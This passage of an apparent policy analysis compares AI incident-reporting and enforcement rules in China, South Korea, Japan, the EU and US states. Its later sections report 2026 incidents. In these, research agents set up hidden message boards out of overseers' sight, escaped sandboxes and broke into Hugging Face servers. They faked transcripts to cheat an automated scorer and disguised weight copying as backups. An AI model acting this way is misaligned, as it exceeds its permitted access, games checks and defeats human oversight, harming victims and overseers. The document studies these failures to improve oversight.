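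South Korea's act distinguishes companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it from those that only use them. An employer that buys hiring software for its own use will usually count as a user, with none of the Article 34 duties. The EU would treat the same employer as a deployer and require it to assign competent people to oversight. In South Korea, the seller therefore has to design supervision for customers who may have no duty under the act to carry it out. Data protection law fills part of this gap by letting people object to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

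The ministry can impose an administrative fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) on an operator that fails to tell users about high-impact or generative AI, does not appoint a required domestic representative, or ignores an order to correct a violation. If a company omits human supervision, the ministry must first find the violation and order the company to stop or correct it, and can fine the company only if it ignores the order. Such an order could cost a large developer far more than the fine.

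The government announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would not investigate or fine companies except in serious cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. The absence of fines by December 2026 is therefore not evidence that companies comply.

### Japan: why the law relies on cooperation

Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect in September 2025. Article 7 requires businesses that develop AI or use it in their work to cooperate with government policy. The law requires no filing, stop function or incident report, and it imposes no fines. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance and advice.

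Japan avoided detailed rules partly because the government wanted more people to use AI. In the communications ministry's 2024 white paper, 9.1% of people surveyed in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China. Officials also argued that existing laws covered many harms and that such rules would soon become outdated. An expert panel had recommended new regulation only where companies' voluntary efforts were not enough.

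Evidence from other industries gives some support to this approach. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely combine learning from incidents with punishing those responsible, because the two aims require different designs. A company that expects a fine may not report a failed attempt to stop an AI system. But Japan's law does not create a dedicated channel for reporting such failures, so removing the threat of a fine does not by itself make companies report them.

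Because Japan relies on cooperation, the government also has few options when a company refuses. In January 2026 officials asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people, and said they would consider legal measures if the situation did not improve. Any penalty would have to come from another law. Companies remain liable under data protection, product safety and civil law. The dispute was about content, and there is still little evidence of how Japan would handle a developer that could not stop its agent.

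### Releasing one agent in all three countries

Suppose the company that built the recruitment agent offers it to employers in Shanghai, Seoul and Osaka. Applicants can now ask it questions in a public chat window. The agent runs on the 400-billion-parameter model.

| | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | Security assessment and filing if the public chat falls under Article 17; usually registration if the model is already filed | The ministry's confirmation of high-impact status is optional; the model's developer submits safety results if Article 32 applies | Nothing under the AI law |
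| Build | Content controls, labels, a complaint channel and a way to refuse purely automated decisions | If high-impact: risk plan, explanations, user protection, human supervision and records | No specific control under the AI law |
| Follow as guidance | Limits on the agent's authority, with the final decision left to the user | The ministry's guidelines on supervision and safety | Government guidelines for AI businesses |
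| Report | Unlawful content; serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours for most operators | No general AI deadline; certain personal data leaks within 72 hours | No AI deadline; certain personal data leaks within about three to five days, then a fuller report |

In China, the company would probably have to switch to a Chinese model that is already filed, as foreign suppliers have generally done. The agent would then look the same to recruiters in Shanghai and Seoul but might respond differently to an instruction to stop. Tests of one version would not be enough to show that the other was under control.

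Suppose an update makes the agent reject everyone with a foreign diploma, and 12 applicants receive a decision before a recruiter halts it. The error alone would probably not trigger a deadline for reporting an AI incident in any of the three countries. In China, the company would have to check whether the rejections involved unlawful discrimination. South Korea's ministry could examine whether supervision was adequate, once it was prepared to investigate. Japanese officials could ask what happened and offer advice.

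If the agent instead emailed the files of 1,500 applicants to the wrong employer, data protection law would apply. The company's duty to report would depend on whose data had leaked, regardless of how long the agent had ignored its stop command. The leak would exceed the 1,000-person threshold in both South Korea and Japan, so the company would have 72 hours to report it in South Korea and about three to five days in Japan. In China, data protection law would require the company to act and notify the authorities immediately, even though the leak would be below the million-person threshold in the cybersecurity rules.

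## Reporting a safety incident

When an agent emails job applicants' files to the wrong employer, the company can check the incident against a numerical threshold in data protection law, such as 1,000 people affected, but no such threshold exists for an agent that stops obeying instructions. AI laws in the EU and three US states require developers to report certain failures, some within 24 hours and others within 15 days, but most of these duties begin only after serious harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, and lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI had to tell any AI regulator.

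### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
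- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), under the Commission's draft guidance, the seriousness of property damage depends partly on how permanent it is. The Rotterdam wholesaler's lost orders are therefore less likely to count as a serious incident, since staff restored them in two days. The recruitment agent that rejects everyone with a foreign diploma may be a stronger case, because EU anti-discrimination law protects a fundamental right.

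Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The final deadline runs from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer became aware of the incident. If a recruiter notices the fault on Monday and tells the software company on Friday, four days of a 15-day deadline may already have passed.

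The reporting duty was due to start in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*. But the July 2026 amendment postponed the main high-risk rules, so the duty will probably have little effect before December 2027.

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The article does not set a deadline in days, but the Code of Practice does. The Code's deadlines run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved.

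| Event | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

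Article 73 also has a two-day limit for "widespread infringements", which harm people in several EU countries.

The five-day category is the most relevant to loss of control but has the weakest legal basis. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity, so a provider could argue that a breach that leads to none of the four outcomes it lists is not a serious incident, and that the provider must report the breach only because it signed the Code.

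The Commission published a reporting template for these models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, so a company that is unsure whether an event qualifies takes less risk by reporting it.

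### Critical safety incidents in the US states

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition has four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
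2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth category can apply before anyone suffers harm.

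In California, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a safety incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's general limit is 72 hours. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, and developers should check the enacted Illinois text for its deadline.

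California's report can be short. It must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use. The report goes to the state, not the public, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, so a company attacked by an agent does not have to wait for the developer to report it.

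### From the first alert to the final report

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model receives an alert about unusual outgoing traffic. On 3 March its engineers confirm that an agent in everyday internal use has copied the model's weights to a rented server and disguised the transfer as a routine backup. Nobody has been hurt. The developer could proceed as follows:

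1. *Detect.* Somebody needs the authority to stop the agent before anyone fully understands the alert. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a rule for its most severe alerts: responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
2. *Classify.* Under the EU Code, a model that copies out its own weights is a cybersecurity breach. In the US states, the lost weights are not enough without an injury, so the question is whether the disguised backup fits the fourth category.
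3. *Start the clock.* Counting from 3 March, the report is due in New York by 6 March, in the EU by 8 March and in California by 18 March. A regulator might count from the alert on 1 March, so the company should record both times and aim for the earlier dates.
4. *Report.* The first report can be incomplete. It should separate what the company knows from what it suspects.
5. *Follow up.* While the incident is unresolved, signatories of the Code must update the AI Office at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved.
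6. *Preserve records.* Signatories must keep them for at least five years. The work starts with the first alert, because engineers who wipe the rented server to remove the stolen weights could also destroy the evidence of what happened there.

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the incident's causes. The provider can still halt the system, but it should copy the logs and settings before repairing anything.

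### The attack on Hugging Face

In spring 2026 OpenAI was training new research models in sandboxes. Many of the agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with one another. In May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking for it in an internal software store that other agents also used. Others found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way through the store to the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access at about that time.

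OpenAI's technical report describes two further warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the store offline and closed the routes they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. The people leading the response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

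The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can break into software, and some of its tasks are impossible. On 8 July agents set up a new message board and got back onto the internet. They began searching for ways to disguise cheating as a legitimate solution, and some identified Hugging Face as a possible source of useful material. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained limited private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

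Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. The company linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, informed Hugging Face and went public the next day. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning, improved after the incident, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was not running the monitors it had at the time on these tests.

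### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI and independent investigators from METR and Redwood Research each published a report on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the independent one 91 (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. The internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, for about 5%.

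The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spoke to nine researchers in some depth and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They took no payment. But OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from the final week. The agreement limited the work to seven questions about what the agents did and why, and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the company's own investigation. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used.

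The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The investigators caught several errors, expected that others remained and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

The report is strong evidence about the agents' behaviour during one week. It contains very little evidence about OpenAI's conduct, which a regulator would need to judge whether the company reported in time. The dates of the missed warnings come from OpenAI, and checking them was outside the investigators' remit.

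### Whether OpenAI had to tell California

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The first three categories did not apply because there were no deaths, injuries or catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, identify three elements of the fourth category and find each uncertain.

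The evidence of deception became stronger after they wrote. Agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such fakes in about 7% of the transcripts, and all the ones they noticed were small tests. In the cases they saw where agents discussed manipulating transcripts, the target was the test's automated scorer, not people. Attempts to deceive people were rare. In a representative example of the most severe cases, given in Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), an agent wrote a malicious code change with a misleading description.

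This element therefore depends largely on whether an automated scorer counts as part of the developer's "controls or monitoring". It probably should, at least when it is used partly to check for cheating. Companies increasingly use software to monitor agents, so the category would cover fewer and fewer incidents if deceiving that software never counted.

KQED reads California's law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour in question. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not to find out whether agents would fake their records or attack a real company.

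The hardest element is materially increased catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, so the attack fits that part of the definition. But the risk must also be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena think the limited harm at Hugging Face falls far short of that. OpenAI, however, has since called the incident a "warning shot" and said that current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible.

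Snow spoke 16 days before the two reports appeared. A developer could use the evidence in them to make a reasonable case for either answer. The same uncertainty would arise in New York and Illinois, which share the definition.

### Whether OpenAI had to tell the EU

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, but this does not prove that it was required to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market.

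GPT-5.6 Sol's small part in the incident may settle the question. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that this model was already available in Europe, so its provider had a duty to report serious incidents. OpenAI acknowledges that agents running on the model reproduced one of the attacks and copied private data into a public dataset. Küsters's argument would be much stronger if the research model had acted alone.

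The event must also count as a serious incident. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, so the best argument that the event qualifies under the Act is probably that it seriously harmed property. The event fits the Code more easily because the Code mentions cyberattacks. OpenAI connected its models to the attack on 20 July, so the first report would be due by 25 July.

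An earlier deadline may have been more important. On 5 July OpenAI found that its own software store had been compromised, and it had already traced similar activity to its agents. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model, a report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could reply that a breach confined to its own network was not serious. But somebody would have had to explain what the agents had been doing to write the report, and that might have alerted the right people to the message board.

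### Anthropic, the German wiki and RubyGems

In April 2026 a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a sandbox and send a message. According to KQED, it did so and then built a way to reach the wider internet. The state definition's exclusion for evaluations would apply to the escape, because the researcher had asked for it. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers the model's route to the wider internet. Later in the year, models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' working systems. Mission Local reports that California's law did not cover those incidents either.

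OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring. They used it for two months to pass messages to one another and wrote about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Researchers outside OpenAI, named in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*, exposed this. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

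Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the EU. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed receiving a report but would not say when it had arrived. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The Next Web's account is more specific, but without a date, outsiders cannot judge whether the report came "without undue delay". The wiki also fits the Code's categories poorly, since the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable damage.

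Independent researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. If OpenAI's account is right, there may have been nothing to report, but the Office would need evidence from the company to check that account.

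### Control can fail without injury

Suppose a delivery robot that runs on a frontier model ignores its stop command and breaks a pedestrian's wrist. The developer would have good reason to file a report in California, because a loss of control caused bodily injury. State officials thought no report was due when 700 agents attacked a company. The robot's failure may be much less informative about future risk than that attack, but the injury makes it easier to classify.

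Whether a failure injures anyone often depends on what the system happens to be connected to. Suppose that one failed stop command in 200 leads to an injury, and that ten commands fail each month across the industry. A regulator that hears only about injuries would wait, on average,

200 / 10 = 20 months

for its first report. If developers also reported failures without injuries, it would hear of about ten in the first month and could look for a common cause.

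Waiting for harm also conflicts with the purpose of reporting. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty to report as an early warning system that should reveal dangerous patterns. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes and attempts to hide evidence, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A rule based on injury would probably have missed nearly all of these incidents.

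The argument for a harm-based rule is that it is clear and produces few reports. A company can establish that someone has broken a wrist much more easily than that a model was deceptive. Arnold and Llerena object that California's fourth category adds to this difficulty, because a developer must resolve hard questions before it reports, even though the report is supposed to supply the information needed to resolve them.

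A better rule would require developers to report events that engineers can check in their logs, such as an agent leaving its permitted environment, entering an outside system without permission or continuing to run after a stop command. None of these requires a judgment about the agent's intentions. The Rotterdam agent would meet the last condition, and the attack on Hugging Face would meet at least the first two.

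### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six incidents. In one, a model searched public code for other people's access keys and then made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a case for review. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can take it to senior leadership.

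Twelve business days is a little over two weeks, close to California's limit of 15 days. The framework covers far more behaviour than the state's definition, and the reports are public. But complex cases involving other companies go on a slower track with no fixed deadline. This would probably include an attack like the one on Hugging Face, so the most serious incidents could have no fixed deadline. OpenAI can also change the framework at any time.

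### What better reporting would cost

Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders have also called for strengthening California's law. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, makes seven recommendations for the EU and the US states. The events of the summer support most of them, though each has a drawback.

| GovAI's recommendation | Evidence from 2026 | Main difficulty |
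|---|---|---|
| Include near misses | OpenAI had warnings in May, June and early July | Regulators may receive too many reports |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The attack on Hugging Face began in a test | Reports may reveal confidential research |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI set the dates and scope of the outside investigation | Few people have the skills |
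| Make agents easier to attribute | Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents | An agent that evades controls may also lose or hide its identifier |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | The transcripts had no times for individual actions | Storage and privacy |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI filed no formal EU report on RubyGems | Careless companies may escape penalties |
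| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Agents got around OpenAI's repairs within days | Published details may help attackers |

Near misses are the most valuable addition and potentially the most burdensome. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. A regulator would want to know about that failure, but would not want a report every time a coding agent tries a forbidden command and the system blocks it.

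Suppose developers file 600 near-miss reports a month and an official needs four hours to review each. Reviewing them all takes 2,400 hours, the work of 16 full-time officials at 150 hours each. If only 12 reports reveal something important, the officials spend 98% of their time on the rest and may begin to skim. If developers filed individual reports only when an agent got past a safeguard, and there were 30 such cases a month, one official could review them all in 120 hours. A quarterly summary could cover the blocked attempts and show whether they were becoming more common.

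Over-reporting also burdens the people handling an incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report once the developer has dealt with the problem. They also warn that if a duty to report depends on a company's own risk assessment, the company has a reason to assess less. A near-miss rule has the same weakness, because a developer with poor monitoring would discover little and report little. Regulators would therefore also have to set minimum standards for monitoring.

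Safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly, address the conflict between learning and punishment that Wei and Heim describe. But full immunity would go too far, because a company that ran dangerous tests without a sandbox could protect itself by filing quickly. A narrower safe harbour could stop regulators from using the report itself as evidence for a fine, while leaving them free to act on facts they establish independently. It could also exclude companies that conceal something, and it could preserve victims' claims for compensation.

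Independent investigation would need money as well as legal powers. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI during their six days at the company. A state emergency office could hardly pay for many investigations on that scale, but it could set the questions and dates and require the developer to pay for the computing. In the Hugging Face case, the office's investigation would have started in May.

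## What regulators can do when control fails

California's emergency office mainly collects reports, so other authorities have to act on control failures. In the EU, the AI Office can question a provider and test its model, and its parent body, the European Commission, can restrict sales and impose fines. In US states, the attorney general has to go to court. By early December, the Commission had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents of summer 2026, and California had sued OpenAI over them.

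### The AI Office's powers

The powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2026. They come from Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act and become gradually more severe:

1. *Request information.* The provider has to supply documents or answer questions.
2. *Evaluate the model.* The Commission can do this if the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk.
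3. *Demand measures.* It can tell the provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.
4. *Restrict, withdraw or recall.* It can limit sales of the model or take it off the EU market.
5. *Fine.* It can penalise a breach of the Act, an incomplete or misleading answer, a refusal of access, or a failure to carry out a measure it demanded.

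The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission needs formal proceedings only to impose a fine, so it can use its other powers before opening any.

When the Commission requests access to a model, it must specify what the provider has to make available, on what conditions and by when. It may ask for source code, weights and the machines that host the model, and for the ability to change the system's state during a test. Its access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. Outside assessors such as Transluce have had to negotiate for much more limited access.

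The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logs of what the evaluators do. This makes it harder for the provider to learn the test questions and train its model to pass. But logs can also show that a model has escaped its sandbox, so evaluators who suspect that a model can do this would need to keep their own.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. Such an order requires a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one. The implementing regulation is based on two provisions of the Act, on evaluations and fines, and a provider might argue in court that these do not allow the Commission to create a new power to block sales. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already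 lets it restrict a model.

Several of these powers, such as taking a model off the market, would achieve little against a model used only inside the company that developed it. Questioning the developer, testing the model and demanding better containment would be more useful, but each of these depends on whether the Act covers the model.

### How a provider can defend itself

The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, in at least 12-point type, though evidence can go into annexes. Three weeks is a short time to reconstruct what 700 agents did, but the provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons, and it will usually know from earlier requests what the Commission is interested in.

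The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the findings. It gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, but they must not share what they read with the company. This restriction protects a victim such as Hugging Face, which may have handed over details of its own security, but the engineers who know the model best may never see some of the evidence about it. The outside experts have one week to ask for a version the company can read.

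The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Time spent in court does not count toward these limits. If an infringement ended on 13 July 2026 and the Commission sent a request in mid-October, the deadline would move from July 2031 to October 2031. Later steps could extend it to July 2036.

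A case can also end without a fine if the provider offers commitments and the Commission makes them binding. The Commission can reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitments, if it gave misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

### How large the fine can be

The maximum is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, also reports. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of

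€15 million / 0.03 = €500 million.

| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | 3% |

For any company with annual sales above €500 million, the maximum fine is therefore about 11 days' sales. The fine may be much lower, because the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

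Suppose the provider with €20 billion in turnover could gain €100 million by launching a model before its containment is ready. If it expects the Commission to fine it the full €600 million when it is caught, the expected fine exceeds the gain only if the chance of being caught is above one in six. If it expects a fine of €60 million, launching early is profitable even if it is certain to be caught.

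Losing access to the EU market may be a larger threat than a fine. If the same provider makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, it sells about €333 million there each month, so two months off the market would cost it about €667 million in sales, more than the highest possible fine. Lost sales are not the same as lost profit, but customers who switch to a competitor may not come back.

National authorities will impose the fines for high-risk systems. Breaches of the oversight duties carry the same maximum of €15 million or 3% of turnover, but small and medium-sized companies face the *lower* of the two. If the Rotterdam wholesaler has a turnover of €40 million, its maximum fine for assigning nobody to oversee the recruitment agent would be €1.2 million. It could not be fined for this before the duties begin in December 2027.

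### What state penalties deter

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's amended RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These caps are a tenth of those in the version the legislature passed in 2025. Illinois sets its own amounts in the enacted text of SB 315.

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns about $38,000 a minute, so a $1 million penalty equals 26 minutes' revenue. That penalty may be enough to make the company publish a framework, because publishing one costs little and failing to do so is easy to notice. It is unlikely to persuade the company to delay a profitable model by a month because its framework requires another round of tests. A New York developer that has already broken the law once would risk $3 million, or 79 minutes' revenue for a company with the same revenue.

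The size of the penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If a company breaks the same promise in 40 separate tests, California could argue for 40 violations and a penalty of up to $40 million. A lawsuit can also force the company to hand over internal documents, and customers may care more about what the documents contain than about the penalty.

### The Commission's first requests

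The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August, before the reports on OpenAI and Anthropic. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) says the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

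On 9 October the European Commission's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. The Commission says the meeting also covered recursive self-improvement and how well people can monitor models. The panel consists of 60 independent experts, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation. Virkkunen told the panel that the requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

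Euronews reported on 14 October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. A formal request puts more pressure on a company because the Commission can fine it for an incomplete answer.

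Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. The proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc, who relays the report, adds that the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That case would rest on Article 55, and OpenAI and Anthropic would probably invoke the Act's research exemption.

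A Commission spokesperson was more cautious, telling Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information, for which we are currently assessing ...". As of 6 December it had not announced any proceedings. Press reports that the Commission is "investigating" the companies are consistent with this, since it can gather information for months before it opens a case. Opening a case would not mean that it had found an infringement.

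The dates could also cause difficulty. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the article on fines did not apply until 2 August 2026, almost three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. EU law forbids penalties heavier than those that applied at the time of the conduct. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Commission cannot fine it for anything it did in July, whatever the research exemption means. The Commission would have a better case if it could show that a failure continued after 2 August, for example that OpenAI still had not adequately assessed the risk that its agents would escape. It could also fine either company for a misleading answer given in the autumn.

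### Whether a vague duty can support a fine

Article 55 sets no acceptable level of risk, and the Code lets providers choose their own risk tiers. A company facing a €600 million fine could therefore object that the rules did not make clear what was required. EU law does require penalties to have a clear basis, so that people can know in advance what they may be punished for.

Even so, the courts do not require every duty to be precise. In 2015 the Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had helped other companies run cartels. The EU's ban on cartels does not mention consultants, but the court held that the firm should have expected the ban to cover its conduct, if necessary after taking legal advice. Data protection law also relies on general terms. In 2020 Britain's regulator fined British Airways £20 million for failing to take the "appropriate" security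 measures that EU law required.

A large AI developer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen any duty to contain a model trained to break into computers, because it has lawyers and safety staff, and the Code describes in some detail what the Commission expects. It would have a better argument that it did enough to meet that duty. If it used a sandbox, monitored its agents and repaired the flaws it found, the Commission would have to explain why those measures were inadequate without a standard that defines how much is enough.

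An escape does not by itself prove that the safeguards were inadequate. In a 2023 judgment about hackers who stole data from Bulgaria's tax authority, the Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not automatically mean that the victim's security was inadequate. The authority still had to show that its measures were appropriate, but in proceedings for a fine under the AI Act, the Commission would have the burden of proof.

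Some grounds for a fine are much easier to prove than others:

| Alleged breach | What the Commission has to show |
|---|---|
| Incomplete or misleading answer | The request, the answer and the document that the provider left out |
| Refusal of access to a model | The decision and the missed deadline |
| No assessment of a known risk | That the provider knew of the risk and has no record of assessing it |
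| Inadequate safeguards | What adequate safeguards would have been, and that the provider was at least negligent |

The attack on Hugging Face may fall between the last two rows. OpenAI resumed testing two days after it found its software store compromised, before the people in charge understood the agents' message board. The Commission might be able to show that resuming so soon was negligent without defining a perfect sandbox.

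The Commission can also make a vague duty precise before fining a provider. It could evaluate a model, demand that no test agent have a route to the internet, and fine the provider if any agent still has one. Reaching a fine this way takes longer and leaves the original failure unpunished, but the fine is more likely to survive an appeal, and the demand addresses the danger sooner than a long court case about past conduct would.

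### California's investigation and lawsuit

California moved faster. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which the foundation controls. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models for testing, assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, and then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity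 failures* (2026), the complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

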